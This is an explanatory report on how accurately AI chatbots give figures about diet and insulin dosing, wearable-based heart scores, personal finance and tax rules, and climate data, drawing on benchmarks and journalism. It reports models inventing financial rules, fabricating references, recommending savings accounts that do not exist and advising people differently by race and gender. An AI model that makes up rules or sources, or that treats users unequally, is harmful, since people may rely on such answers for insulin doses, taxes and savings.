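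The other three models did much better when the researchers used a detailed prompt written for a food-logging app. When the researchers asked a plain question and requested only a number, which is closer to how most people ask, the problem was severe in six of the seven models.

The models mostly had the information they needed. When asked for the calories in 100 grams, the four worst models were typically off by 11% to 21%, and three of them multiplied correctly once the prompt contained the right figure. A user with a kitchen scale can weigh the food, ask for the calories per 100 grams and multiply. Riccio and colleagues didn't test the commercial models that most people use, but the pattern in Li's results suggests that those models can make similar errors. The people most affected are those who eat unusually small or large amounts, including some who are ill or have an eating disorder.

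People make the same mistake when they recall what they ate, and nutritionists call it the flat-slope syndrome. Human estimates are a fairer standard for chatbots than the kitchen scale, because a dieter without a chatbot doesn't have a perfect measurement either. The Perth trial also tested four ways of recording a day's food. With two online questionnaires that volunteers filled in themselves, the average estimate was close to the truth, but the standard deviation was 29%, so about 95% of daily estimates would fall within roughly 57 percentage points of the average. When trained analysts worked from people's own food photographs, the same share would fall within about 29 points.

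The models' equivalent was 28 to 41 points with two photographs and 44 to 68 with one. Li lists the trial's results but does not compare them with the models', because the two sets come from different days and perhaps different people. As a rough guide, a current model with two good photographs is probably more accurate than a person filling in a questionnaire, and the best models are close to a trained analyst's accuracy. With one photograph, the advantage over the questionnaire mostly disappears. The volunteers' photographs included a colour card and came from a single kitchen, so a dim picture of a restaurant curry may well give worse results.

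### Carbohydrates and insulin

People with type 1 diabetes have to match their insulin to the carbohydrate they eat, so a bad estimate can affect their health within hours. Each person has their own ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. At one unit per 10 grams, a meal with 60 grams needs 6 units. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low.

Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, an April 2026 post on a diabetes technology blog, tests how consistent AI models' carbohydrate estimates are. The author photographed 13 meals with a phone and sent each picture more than 500 times to each of four models, making 26,904 queries in total. The wording came from a prompt used in iAPS, an open-source system that delivers insulin automatically. The answers varied even though the author chose the lowest randomness setting available.

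The worst case was a photograph of a plate of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the doses would be 5.5 and 48.4 units, a difference of 42.9 units. The author calls this a potential fatality, which is fair for an app that delivers whatever dose the estimate implies. A death is less likely if a person reads the number first, because hardly anyone with diabetes would believe that one plate held 484 grams. The two figures are also the extremes of more than 500 answers, and most users would get something in between.

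The errors on a cheese sandwich in the same test are a more realistic danger. According to the packet, its two slices of bread contained 40 grams of carbohydrate, so the right dose was 4 units of insulin. GPT-5.4's estimates averaged 74 grams, which would lead to a dose of 7.4 units, nearly double the correct one but not obviously absurd. The other three models estimated about 28 grams, which would lead to a dose 1.2 units too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost exactly that answer 510 times. Asking again is a sensible way to catch an unstable estimate, but it would have made Claude's wrong answer look more trustworthy.

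For five of the photographs, the models' answers could be checked against packet labels or weighed portions. On these, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers and 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have put the dose off by more than 2 units. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12% of answers would have caused an error of more than 5 units, a level the post associates with low blood sugar so severe that the person needs someone else's help. None of Claude's answers would have caused an error of more than 2 units. Five photographs are too few to rank the models for food in general, but they show that such errors are not isolated. The models' confidence scores for each item of food had almost no relation to accuracy.

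Users never take exactly the same picture twice, so sending a chatbot one photograph hundreds of times misses some of the variation in the estimates they would get. For *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, Wang, Lane and Waki collected 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same meal from different angles or with the dishes rearranged. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about each photograph 60 times. Estimates from GPT-5.1, the newer model, varied more overall, mainly because they changed more when the picture changed. The researchers measured only consistency, so GPT-4o could still have been the less accurate model.

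Another study looks much more encouraging. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* (Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues, 2026) compared the four chatbots with two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist on 124 meals. The specialists' median estimate was 30.32 grams of carbohydrate and ChatGPT's was 30.75. ChatGPT met the study's criterion for clinical equivalence, a margin of 5% either way, and Gemini and DeepSeek met a looser one of 10%. The researchers concluded that such tools, particularly ChatGPT, may be useful aids for people with type 1 diabetes.

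The task partly explains the difference from the Diabettech results. Zagaroli and colleagues described the meals in words, so the chatbots didn't have to recognise the food. The models Diabettech tested misidentified something in 8 of the 13 photographs, and one sometimes reported meat in the cheese sandwich. The standard of comparison also differed. The specialists calculated their figures from food tables, and a chatbot that has learned the same tables can closely match those figures even if the food on a real plate differs.

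The other part is statistical. This kind of equivalence test checks whether the average difference is small, so high and low estimates can cancel out. If a chatbot estimates two 40-gram meals at 20 and 60 grams, its average is correct, but the doses would be 2 and 6 units when each should have been 4. This happened with real meals in Li's study, where five models passed a test of average agreement but four of them failed the test for single days.

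The same distinction applies to repeated questions. Li put 100 meals to each model three times. Two answers about the same meal differed by 6% to 12% of its true energy on average, but the average error moved by at most 1.4 percentage points because some meals' estimates went up while others went down. The answers were still much steadier than those about the paella. The two results don't conflict, because Li tested calorie estimates from newer models and took only three answers per meal.

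Text descriptions don't solve the problem either. On NutriBench, an earlier benchmark of written meal descriptions that Riccio and colleagues cite, the best model came within 7.5 grams of the true carbohydrate content for 66.8% of meals. For someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, about a third of its answers would have put the dose off by more than three-quarters of a unit. In *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, a January 2026 warning from a British diabetes technology network, Street advises users to add details such as the weight of the food, saying this makes answers much more accurate. That is good advice, but Riccio and colleagues' results suggest that some models will not make full use of the weight.

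Chatbots also seem more likely to overestimate carbohydrate than to underestimate it, which is the more dangerous error. All four of Diabettech's models overestimated on average. In Li's study, seven of the eight newer models overestimated the day's carbohydrate by 11% to 25%, even with two photographs. For someone who eats 200 grams a day, that is 22 to 50 grams too many, or 2 to 5 extra units of insulin. People who take insulin before eating, as most are advised to, don't yet have the second photograph when they choose their dose.

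None of these carbohydrate studies gave the same photographs to people with diabetes, so it is unclear whether people would do better. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the Diabettech post, and the author replied that people are known to be inaccurate too, but that their estimates are less scattered. The experiment didn't test this, though it is plausible for someone who eats the same breakfast every day and sees what it does to their blood sugar.

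### Watches, fitness scores and personal risk

Figures about food can at least be checked against a true value, but questions such as "how healthy is my heart?" often have no single correct number. Chatbots now answer such questions from much more personal data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and users can connect it to wearables, apps and medical records (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*).

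Geoffrey Fowler, the columnist whose recorded resting heart rate jumped with each new Apple Watch, writes in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he gave the chatbot ten years of data, including 29 million steps. He asked it for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. After he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D, and when he repeated the question, it varied between an F and a B. Claude, given the same kind of data, graded him between a C and a B−. His doctor told him that his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong.

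Much of ChatGPT's poor grade came from VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during hard exercise. Doctors measure it with a treadmill and a mask. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* explains that an Apple Watch estimates it from the heart's response to outdoor walks, runs or hikes on fairly level ground, and that users also enter their age, sex, height and weight. According to Fowler, independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates run low by an average of 13%.

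An error of that size can make a fitter-than-average person appear less fit than average. Suppose that men of a certain age have an average VO2 max of 38 with a standard deviation of 8 (these figures are also invented). A man with a true value of 40 is at the 60th percentile. If his watch reads 13% low, it shows 34.8, which is the 34th percentile. A chatbot that used the right table and did the arithmetic correctly would still tell him that two-thirds of his peers are fitter than he is.

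A watch with little average error can have the same problem. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Pixel Watch 3 with a treadmill test in 34 people. The watch's readings were only about half a unit too low on average, but the errors for individuals varied widely, much like those in the calorie estimates. So a chatbot that treats a watch's reading as fact can be wrong even when the watch is accurate on average.

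A letter grade also can't be checked against anything, because it comes with no comparison group or time period. Doctors who want to know someone's risk of heart disease usually put age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking into a published calculator, which gives the chance of a heart attack or stroke over a period such as ten years. These calculators can be wrong for an individual too, but the same inputs always give the same answer. ChatGPT had Fowler's blood pressure and cholesterol, yet it relied heavily on his VO2 max and on heart-rate variability, another watch reading that the cardiologist Eric Topol told him was too fuzzy to be the main basis for the assessment. In some conversations it also lost track of his age and sex, both of which a risk calculator needs.

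Fowler is one user, and he tested an early version. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the large swings in his grades and was working to make the answers more stable. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasts his account with that of a US health official's daughter, who has a rare disease and had the opposite experience of the product's accuracy. There doesn't seem to be a larger public test of ChatGPT Health or its competitors on wearable data, so nobody outside the companies can say which experience is more typical.

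Fowler did like using the product to plot his data and answer narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children. A chatbot can answer that question by comparing his step counts before and after, without choosing a population to compare him with or judging the health of his heart.

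## How reliable are chatbots' sums and figures about money?

A sum about money usually has one correct answer. For example, the balance of a savings account after 18 months can be calculated from the deposit and the interest rate. But many money questions also depend on a rule, such as the limit on how much a person may pay into a pension before tax is due. Chatbots often got everyday sums wrong in 2025. Newer models calculate much better, but their answers about rules were still often wrong or incomplete in September 2026.

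### Everyday sums

In 2025, three researchers asked four chatbots 12 finance questions, and the best scored 5 out of 12. Al-Sibai reports in *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice* that Grok 3 added $3,700 in rent to $200 in utilities and got $4,900.

In October 2025, a larger test, *The ORCA Benchmark* by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, put 500 calculation questions to five free chatbots, each of which got between 45% and 63% of them right. Press coverage, such as Yanatma's *Which AI chatbot is the best at simple math?*, reported this as "roughly a 40 per cent chance" of a wrong answer to everyday maths. The average error rate across the five chatbots was slightly higher, at about 45%.

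One of the questions was about a deposit of $50,000 at 5% a year, with interest added weekly, for 18 months. The weekly rate is 0.05 / 52, and 18 months is 78 weeks if a year has exactly 52, so the balance is

50,000 × (1 + 0.05 / 52)^78 = $53,892.27

The table shows the five answers to that question, and how often each chatbot was right on the benchmark's finance questions and overall.

| Chatbot | Answer | Miss | Finance questions right | All questions right |
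|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $53,892.27 | none | 76.7% | 63.0% |
| Grok 4 | $53,892.27 | none | 76.7% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $53,890.45 | −$1.82 | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 | $53,908.65 | +$16.38 | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $53,906.50 | +$14.23 | 41.9% | 45.2% |

The researchers marked the last three wrong. ChatGPT's answer was off by 0.03%, or about two days' interest, and nobody would choose a different savings account because of it. The reference answer is itself a simplification, because 18 months contain about 78.3 weeks. Using that number gives about $53,906, within a dollar of Claude's answer that the researchers marked wrong.

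An answer counted as right only if, after rounding, it exactly matched an online calculator's result. A chatbot that treated the 5% as a monthly rate would have given about $120,331 and scored zero, the same as ChatGPT. The benchmark therefore measures how often chatbots reproduce a calculator's output, which is a much stricter standard than avoiding material errors.

Herambourg and colleagues classified 34.7% of the errors as problems of precision or rounding. If all of those were harmless and counted as correct, the average score would rise from about 54% to about 70%. This adjustment is rough because they classified a ChatGPT answer that was off by $16 as a calculation error, and a rounding error early in a long sum can grow.

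The choice of questions also lowered the scores. The researchers left out the most trivial sums, which are a large part of what people ask. If half of someone's sums were trivial and a chatbot got all of those right, an error rate of 45% would fall to about 23%. More than a quarter of the questions were about physics, including one on the stress concentration factor of a metal composite. Only 43 of the 500 were about finance, so a single question changes a chatbot's finance score by more than two percentage points.

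Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators. They based the questions on the topics of its calculators and took the correct answers from its software. Their paper recommends that language models pass exact calculations to dedicated programs. That is good advice, but the company would benefit if people followed it.

### A $46,000 difference

In another, more serious published example, a 35-year-old with $40,000 saved puts away $500 a month until retirement at 67, at a return of 7% a year. Omni's answer was $1,009,919.76 and Grok's was $1,056,211.38, about $46,000 more.

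The savings already in the account grow to 40,000 × 1.07^32, or about $348,611. The new savings come to $6,000 a year. If each year's $6,000 arrives on the last day of the year, it adds up to

6,000 × (1.07^32 − 1) / 0.07 = about $661,309

and the total is Omni's figure. If the money arrives on the first day of each year instead, every deposit earns one more year of interest. The $661,309 becomes about $707,601, and the total matches Grok's answer to the cent. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the error to a slip in the growth of the original $40,000, but that slip is worth only about $48.

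Neither assumption fits someone who saves every month. If each deposit earns interest from the day it is made, the total is about $1.03 million, roughly halfway between the two answers. The fault in Grok's figure is an unstated assumption about timing, and Omni's figure depends on one too.

Even $46,000 is small compared with the uncertainty about returns and inflation. If the return is 6% instead of 7%, Omni's method gives about $803,000, which is $206,000 less. Inflation matters even more, because if prices rise by 2.5% a year, $1,009,920 in 32 years will buy what about $458,000 buys today. A reply that gives the total to the cent but mentions neither uncertainty would get full marks on ORCA, yet it could lead someone to save far too little.

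### Newer models and missing details

The ORCA scores are now more than a year old. *FinVeriQA* (2026), a November paper on AI assistants for financial research, gives an idea of how much models differ. Its questions are about companies' results, such as profit margins and the change in revenue from the previous year. Mistral-7B, a small, older model, answered every question with a number and got 29% right. Ministral 3 8B, a newer model of similar size, got 72% right, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did far better than either.

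Some of the remaining mistakes were large enough to matter. Whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, so a fall of 11.30% became a rise of 11.30%. After that fall, a $10,000 investment would be worth $8,870, but a user who relied on Ministral's answer would think it was worth $11,130.

Better arithmetic doesn't help when a question leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (October 2026) tested eight models on questions about Indian taxes and investments, and seven of them got 69% to 90% of their answers wrong when they had no help. When the researchers supplied figures labelled with what they measured, three models gave only 7 wrong answers out of 126 on the same questions. Models that received a single figure usually used it, whether or not it was the right one for the question.

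In one case, an investor makes a long-term gain of Rs 266,118 on shares, having already made Rs 60,000 of such gains earlier in the tax year. India exempts the first Rs 125,000 of these gains each year and taxes the rest at 12.5%, plus a 4% surcharge on the tax, so the correct tax is Rs 26,145. Without information about the earlier gains, a chatbot will apply the whole exemption to the new ones and get Rs 18,345. Its multiplication is correct, but the investor owes 43% more than that.

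The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was wrong in 38 of 126 answers. It mostly pointed out that a detail was missing or asked for it. The researchers chose questions with missing details, so 69% to 90% isn't an error rate for money questions in general. But people do leave such details out, often because they don't know the details matter.

### Rules, limits and deadlines

The largest recent test of chatbots on financial rules comes from Saturn, a British company that makes AI software for financial advisers. For *Artificial Authority* (2026), Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about pensions, tax, mortgages, student loans and debt. It put each question to each model five times, which produced more than 10,000 answers. After excluding one model that its maker had since retired, Saturn found that 43% of the remaining answers were correct.

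Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that the study counted an answer as correct only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Suppose an answer needs six such items and a chatbot gets each one right 90% of the time. If the items are independent, the answer passes 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. With 20 items, it passes only 12% of the time, even though 90% of the items are still right on average.

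These numbers are invented, but the models did answer 12% of hard questions correctly. Saturn defined hard questions as scenarios with several parts, interacting tax rules and answers that need precise figures. According to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), some models failed on these 99% of the time. Saturn's results don't separate failures due to bad advice from failures due to long lists of requirements.

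Only 54% of the answers to the easy questions passed, even though these questions covered general financial knowledge and required no calculation. So weak arithmetic can't be the main explanation for the failures.

More than half of the failures were incomplete answers. Of all the failures, 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Another 6.1% invented a rule, and 2.3% gave outdated guidance. If those shares apply to the 57% of answers that failed, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete and about 25% failed for some other reason. On the same assumption, roughly one answer in 30 failed because it invented a rule, and about one in 75 because its guidance was outdated.

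An answer about pension contributions can leave out a warning about fees and still be useful, but leaving out a deadline can cost someone a year's tax relief. Saturn's pass mark doesn't distinguish between these omissions, just as ORCA doesn't distinguish between $16 and $70,000.

Chatbots sometimes misstate financial rules. In one answer, a model falsely stated that people could stop repaying their student loans by moving abroad. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule, and someone who relied on the answer could have faced a charge of £17,500. Both examples appear in 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' coverage. These errors are dangerous because users have no reason to doubt them. Randall reports that the wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as the right ones.

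Saturn has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary chatbots can't replace advisers. It serves more than 750 advice firms, and in July, Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported that the company planned to launch a new product for such firms in September, the month it published the test. That doesn't make the finding false. Saturn set both the questions and the pass mark, and the 57% figure depends on how strictly it marked, though the examples of invented rules do not.

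### Free and paid models

Free models failed Saturn's test 63% of the time, and paid ones 49%. People who can't afford an adviser are also less likely to pay for a chatbot, so they are more likely to get the less reliable answers and have no adviser to check them with.

Switching from one free model to another may help more than paying. The worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82% of the time, and the best, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna at its highest setting, failed 56% of the time. That 26-point gap is nearly double the average gap between free and paid models. The best model of all, the paid Claude Opus 5 with reasoning turned on, still failed 39% of the time overall and 67% of the time on hard questions. A subscription therefore lowers the risk but doesn't make a chatbot safe to rely on for a complicated tax question.

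### Figures that change, and figures from abroad

The British consumer organisation Which? tested whether chatbots would notice a wrong figure in a question. It asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British account in which savings grow tax-free. The allowance is actually £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake. A saver who trusted the reply could pay in £5,000 too much and break the tax rules. As in the Indian tax case, the chatbots built their answers on the figure the user supplied.

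The question was part of a wider test that Josh Wilson, a data journalist at Which?, describes in the podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe). He put 15 popular money questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and experts scored the answers for accuracy and four other qualities. The tools did well on questions with a stable, widely published answer, such as how much the state pension is worth or how equity release (a way for older homeowners to take money out of their homes) works. When Wilson asked how much he could borrow for a mortgage, most sensibly asked about his income and deposit.

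The chatbots did much worse when asked for the best savings rates. Several replies included wrong rates, and some recommended accounts that didn't exist. Savings rates can change within a week or two, and a page from last month looks much like one from today. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, a reporter asked ChatGPT the same question on several occasions and got different information each time. OpenAI replied that its models have no information about events after their training unless they use tools.

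*FinVeriQA* shows how much a tool can help when a reliable source holds the exact figure. Without a tool, the share prices Mistral gave were off by 210% on average. It put Tesla at $1.00 instead of $407.43 and Alphabet at $1,630 instead of $322.88. When the researchers supplied the live price, all ten answers were exactly right. Britain's best savings account has no equally simple live feed, so a chatbot has to search for it and can find an outdated page or misread a current one.

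Some figures were correct, but for the wrong country. Wilson asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without saying that he was in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini told him that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years. Somebody who relied on the American figure could leave a heart problem from a year ago off the form and later have the insurer refuse a claim. Wilson got much better answers when he mentioned the UK.

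Which? gave Gemini the highest accuracy score in its test, 67%. This isn't comparable with Saturn's 43%, because Which?'s experts gave marks out of 20. A mostly correct answer therefore earned most of the marks, while Saturn would have failed it.

### Do chatbots give the same advice?

Many money questions have no single correct figure, so one way to judge chatbots' answers is to compare them with one another. During one week in August 2025, three researchers, two of them at the University of Georgia, asked the free versions of seven chatbots about three invented households. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes the study, which was published in the Journal of Financial Planning in June 2026.

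The first household was a 30-year-old earning $100,000, an unemployed spouse and two children, in a house with no mortgage. Quartz (2026) reports that the chatbots recommended emergency savings ranging from $19,500 to $37,500. These figures differ widely, but for a family that spends a little over $6,000 a month, they all fit the usual advice to keep enough to cover three to six months of spending. Three months at $6,500 is $19,500, and six months at $6,250 is $37,500. A user would be better off knowing this rule and their own spending than having any one of the figures.

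The chatbots agreed more about retirement. Most recommended withdrawing 4% of savings a year, a traditional rule under which someone with $500,000 takes out $20,000 in the first year and then adjusts for inflation. Peat writes that all seven gave this figure for everyone, while Quartz reports that two suggested 5% for some people. On $500,000, the extra percentage point is $5,000 a year.

Chatbots can agree on a wrong figure, since they could all have learned the same rule of thumb from the same websites. They also tend to fail on the same sums. In ORCA, the correlation between Claude's and DeepSeek's results was 0.65. Given their overall scores, this means that DeepSeek was wrong on about 77% of the questions Claude got wrong, compared with 48% of all questions. Asking a second chatbot is still worthwhile, because two wrong answers often differ, which shows the user that at least one is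 wrong. But matching answers from two chatbots deserve less trust than matching answers from two independent sources.

The Georgia researchers also changed the race and gender of the person in the prompt. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. DeepSeek advised a black man with a low tolerance for risk to invest 75% of his $300,000 in bonds, but advised white men and women with the same risk tolerance to invest 30%. Since answers can change from one attempt to the next, chance may explain part of these differences.

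Newer models still differ in their advice. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor: Same Client, Different Advice* (2026) had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors.

### What people would do otherwise

Whether a chatbot that is wrong 40% of the time is still useful depends on where else its users would turn. Only about 9% of British adults take regulated financial advice, according to 金融界. Most of the rest rely on their own judgement, their families or the internet.

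Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied whether a chatbot's advice would improve on what people already do. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people from age 22 onwards who lost jobs, changed jobs and saw markets rise and fall. Each simulated year, GPT-5.2 received a request written by a real person in a similar situation, with the simulated person's income and savings filled in. The researchers turned its advice into amounts to save, spend and invest, which determined the person's finances at the start of the next year.

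The results were mostly encouraging. Nearly everyone over 30 built up a sizeable savings buffer, and more than 99% invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds. From age 45, they gradually held less in shares. This was closer to what economists recommend than what most participants were doing. The advice also covered things people hadn't asked about. Only 20% mentioned saving in their requests, but 76% of the replies did, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026).

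The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and retirees spent too little of what they had saved. GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. A detailed prompt written by the researchers improved the advice on spending, but few users could write one.

Requests from people with little financial knowledge led to nearly $50,000, or about 4%, less wealth at age 60 than requests from people with more, even with the same income and investment returns. Requests written by women led to nearly $60,000 less than those written by men, mostly because the advice put less of women's money in shares. To find out why, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to otherwise identical requests. The label alone accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended shareholdings, and differences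 in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the Georgia study's, which used three invented households, because random labels on many real requests make chance a less likely explanation.

The simulation doesn't contradict Saturn's test, because broad advice to build a buffer, diversify and take less risk with age can be sound even if the chatbot misstates this year's pension allowance. The simulated people also followed every recommendation. The researchers judged the overall pattern of saving and investing, not whether each tax rule in the replies was correct, so an invented rule that costs £17,500 would not show up in such a test.

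Human advisers make mistakes too. Choukhmane and colleagues cite research on advisers' high fees, poor advice, conflicts of interest and misconduct, and other studies have found that human advisers also treat men and women differently. But nobody appears to have tested human advisers on Saturn's questions with the same all-or-nothing marking, so it is hard to say how much worse a 43% pass rate is than a professional's would be.

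The closest comparison is informal. The magazine Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* (Taylor, 2026) compared chatbots with certified financial planners. According to a summary by the CFP Board, which certifies the planners, the chatbots often gave sound guidance but frequently fell short on personal circumstances and emotions. In the same summary, the board's chief executive says a human should be accountable for financial advice. Choosing a human adviser does not necessarily avoid AI, since a Charles Schwab poll cited by Kiplinger found that 57% of financial advisers use AI tools in their work.

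There is even less evidence on ordinary web search. Which? tested Google's AI Overviews, but those are AI-written answers, and its experts didn't score what a person would have learned by reading the pages underneath. For a published figure such as the ISA allowance, the government's own page is the obvious standard, and finding it takes about as long as getting an answer from a chatbot. A chatbot is more useful for questions like the retirement sum, where no page contains the answer and the user can ask it to repeat the calculation with a 6% return.

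## How reliable are chatbots' figures about climate and weather?

There is much less evidence about climate and weather than about health or money, and most of it is older. The best test of temperatures dates from October 2025, and the comparisons of carbon footprints cover at most 159 products and use older models. Together they suggest that models are fairly accurate about the climate in most places but inaccurate about how it has changed locally. When asked for the carbon footprint of a particular product, a model may give the manufacturer's own figure or one several times too high.

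### Is today's weather unusual?

The correct figure for climate or weather depends on the place, the time of year and the baseline (the past years used for comparison). It also depends on the measure, since a day with a high of 35°C may have an average of 27°C.

The baseline matters because the climate is warming. ERA5, a European reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, shows that Julys over land were on average 1.05°C warmer in 2000–2024 than in 1950–1974. A July that is average for the later period is 1.05°C above the average for the earlier one. If a town's July average varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5°C (an invented figure), that July would be warmer than about 76% of the earlier Julys. "Average" and "warmer than 76% of Julys" are both correct answers, so a chatbot needs to specify its baseline.

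In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested what models know about climate without search or other tools. They asked for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart, and compared the answers with ERA5, a dataset of past weather and climate. They measured root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 3.5°C, and most models had errors between 3°C and 6°C. The largest error, 10.2°C, came from a model that its developers had trained specially on climate texts.

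Most of GPT-5's large errors were in the mountains. Its error was 1.9°C below 500 metres, where 60% of the points lie, but 11.7°C between 2,500 and 3,000 metres, where its answers were nearly always too warm. The test may explain part of this. ERA5 gives an average for a whole square of land, while the prompt named the nearest town, which in the mountains is often in a valley and warmer than its surroundings.

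Even an error of 2°C can change the answer to a user's question. Suppose a town's July days average 22°C with a standard deviation of 3°C. A day that averages 25°C is at the 84th percentile, which is warm but not unusual. If a chatbot gave the normal as 20°C, the same day would appear to be at the 95th percentile, and if it gave 24°C, the day would appear to be at the 63rd. Users may also see slightly larger errors than those in the test, which averaged ten answers for each point, because a user normally gets only one.

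The models did much worse on local change. Asked how much July had warmed at each location between the two periods, GPT-5 gave answers averaging 0.96°C, close to the true average of 1.05°C. But its estimates for individual locations had almost no correlation with how much each had warmed. Mistral Small 3.1, a smaller model, gave about 0.8°C nearly everywhere. Someone who asks how much their town has warmed may therefore get roughly the world's average, much as the personal diabetes risks were no better than a national average.

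Weather services publish averages for their stations, so a chatbot that looks up the average for the right station can avoid most of these errors. The test measured chatbots' answers from memory.

Kuznetsov and colleagues didn't ask about rainfall. The only rainfall results come from the 2024 percentile test, in which GPT-4 Turbo missed by 15 points on weather as a whole. Rain is harder to judge than temperature because many places are dry on most days. If 20 of the 30 days in a typical June have no rain, a day with a light shower is wetter than two-thirds of June days. A chatbot could correctly report that figure and still give the impression of a downpour.

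### Warming, sea level and carbon budgets

Headline climate figures also need a baseline. The standard source is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated that 2011–2020 was 1.09°C warmer than 1850–1900, but only 0.24°C warmer than 1995–2014, which was itself 0.85°C warmer than 1850–1900. Warming also varies by area. The 1.09°C figure is a global average, and the equivalent figures are 1.59°C for land and 0.88°C for the ocean. A chatbot that gives any of these numbers as "global warming so far" without the period and area is giving an incomplete answer.

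The rate of sea level rise depends on the years chosen. According to the same report, the global average rose by 20 centimetres between 1901 and 2018, or about 1.7 millimetres a year. From 2006 to 2018 it rose by 3.7 millimetres a year. Over a century, the first rate would add 17 centimetres and the second 37. Neither is a forecast for a particular beach, because land is sinking in some places and rising in others.

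A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit with a given chance of staying below a given level of warming. For 1.5°C, the IPCC's budget from the start of 2020 was 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance and 400 billion for a 67% chance. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so it will have used about 280 billion by the end of 2026, leaving about 220 billion for a 50% chance or 120 billion for a 67% chance. Newer estimates are lower still. A chatbot that repeats the 500 billion figure is quoting the IPCC correctly but giving more than twice what will be left by then.

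It is hard to say how often chatbots make such mistakes, because broad tests of climate knowledge don't necessarily score the numbers separately. For *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), climate scientists chose about 180 questions that real users had asked a climate chatbot, and approved a marking guide for each. Six models answered without search. The best matched or beat people with PhD-level training, who had help from a weaker model, on knowledge and presentation. These results are good, but the marks are for whole answers of about 500 words. An informal summary, which a language model extracted from the marking, lists "facts and numbers" as a strength of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and a weakness of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

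The models were much less reliable about their sources, making up between 10% and 25% of their references. When the automated marker had the scientists' guide, it often gave high scores to claims that matched the guide but had no supporting reference. So an answer could score well for a correct sea-level figure even if a user who tried to check it would find a broken link.

### What "likely" means

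Many of the IPCC's figures come with a range and a word for how probable that range is. For example, its best estimate of the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3°C, with a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C. A chatbot that answers "3°C" leaves out the uncertainty. If it includes the words "likely" and "very likely", it also has to explain them, because the IPCC gives them fixed meanings.

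| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most readers don't understand the words this way. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they took such terms to mean in 13 sentences from an IPCC report. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that people usually gave less extreme probabilities than the scientists intended. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70%, for instance, will think the statement has a 30% chance of being wrong, when the IPCC means 10% at most.

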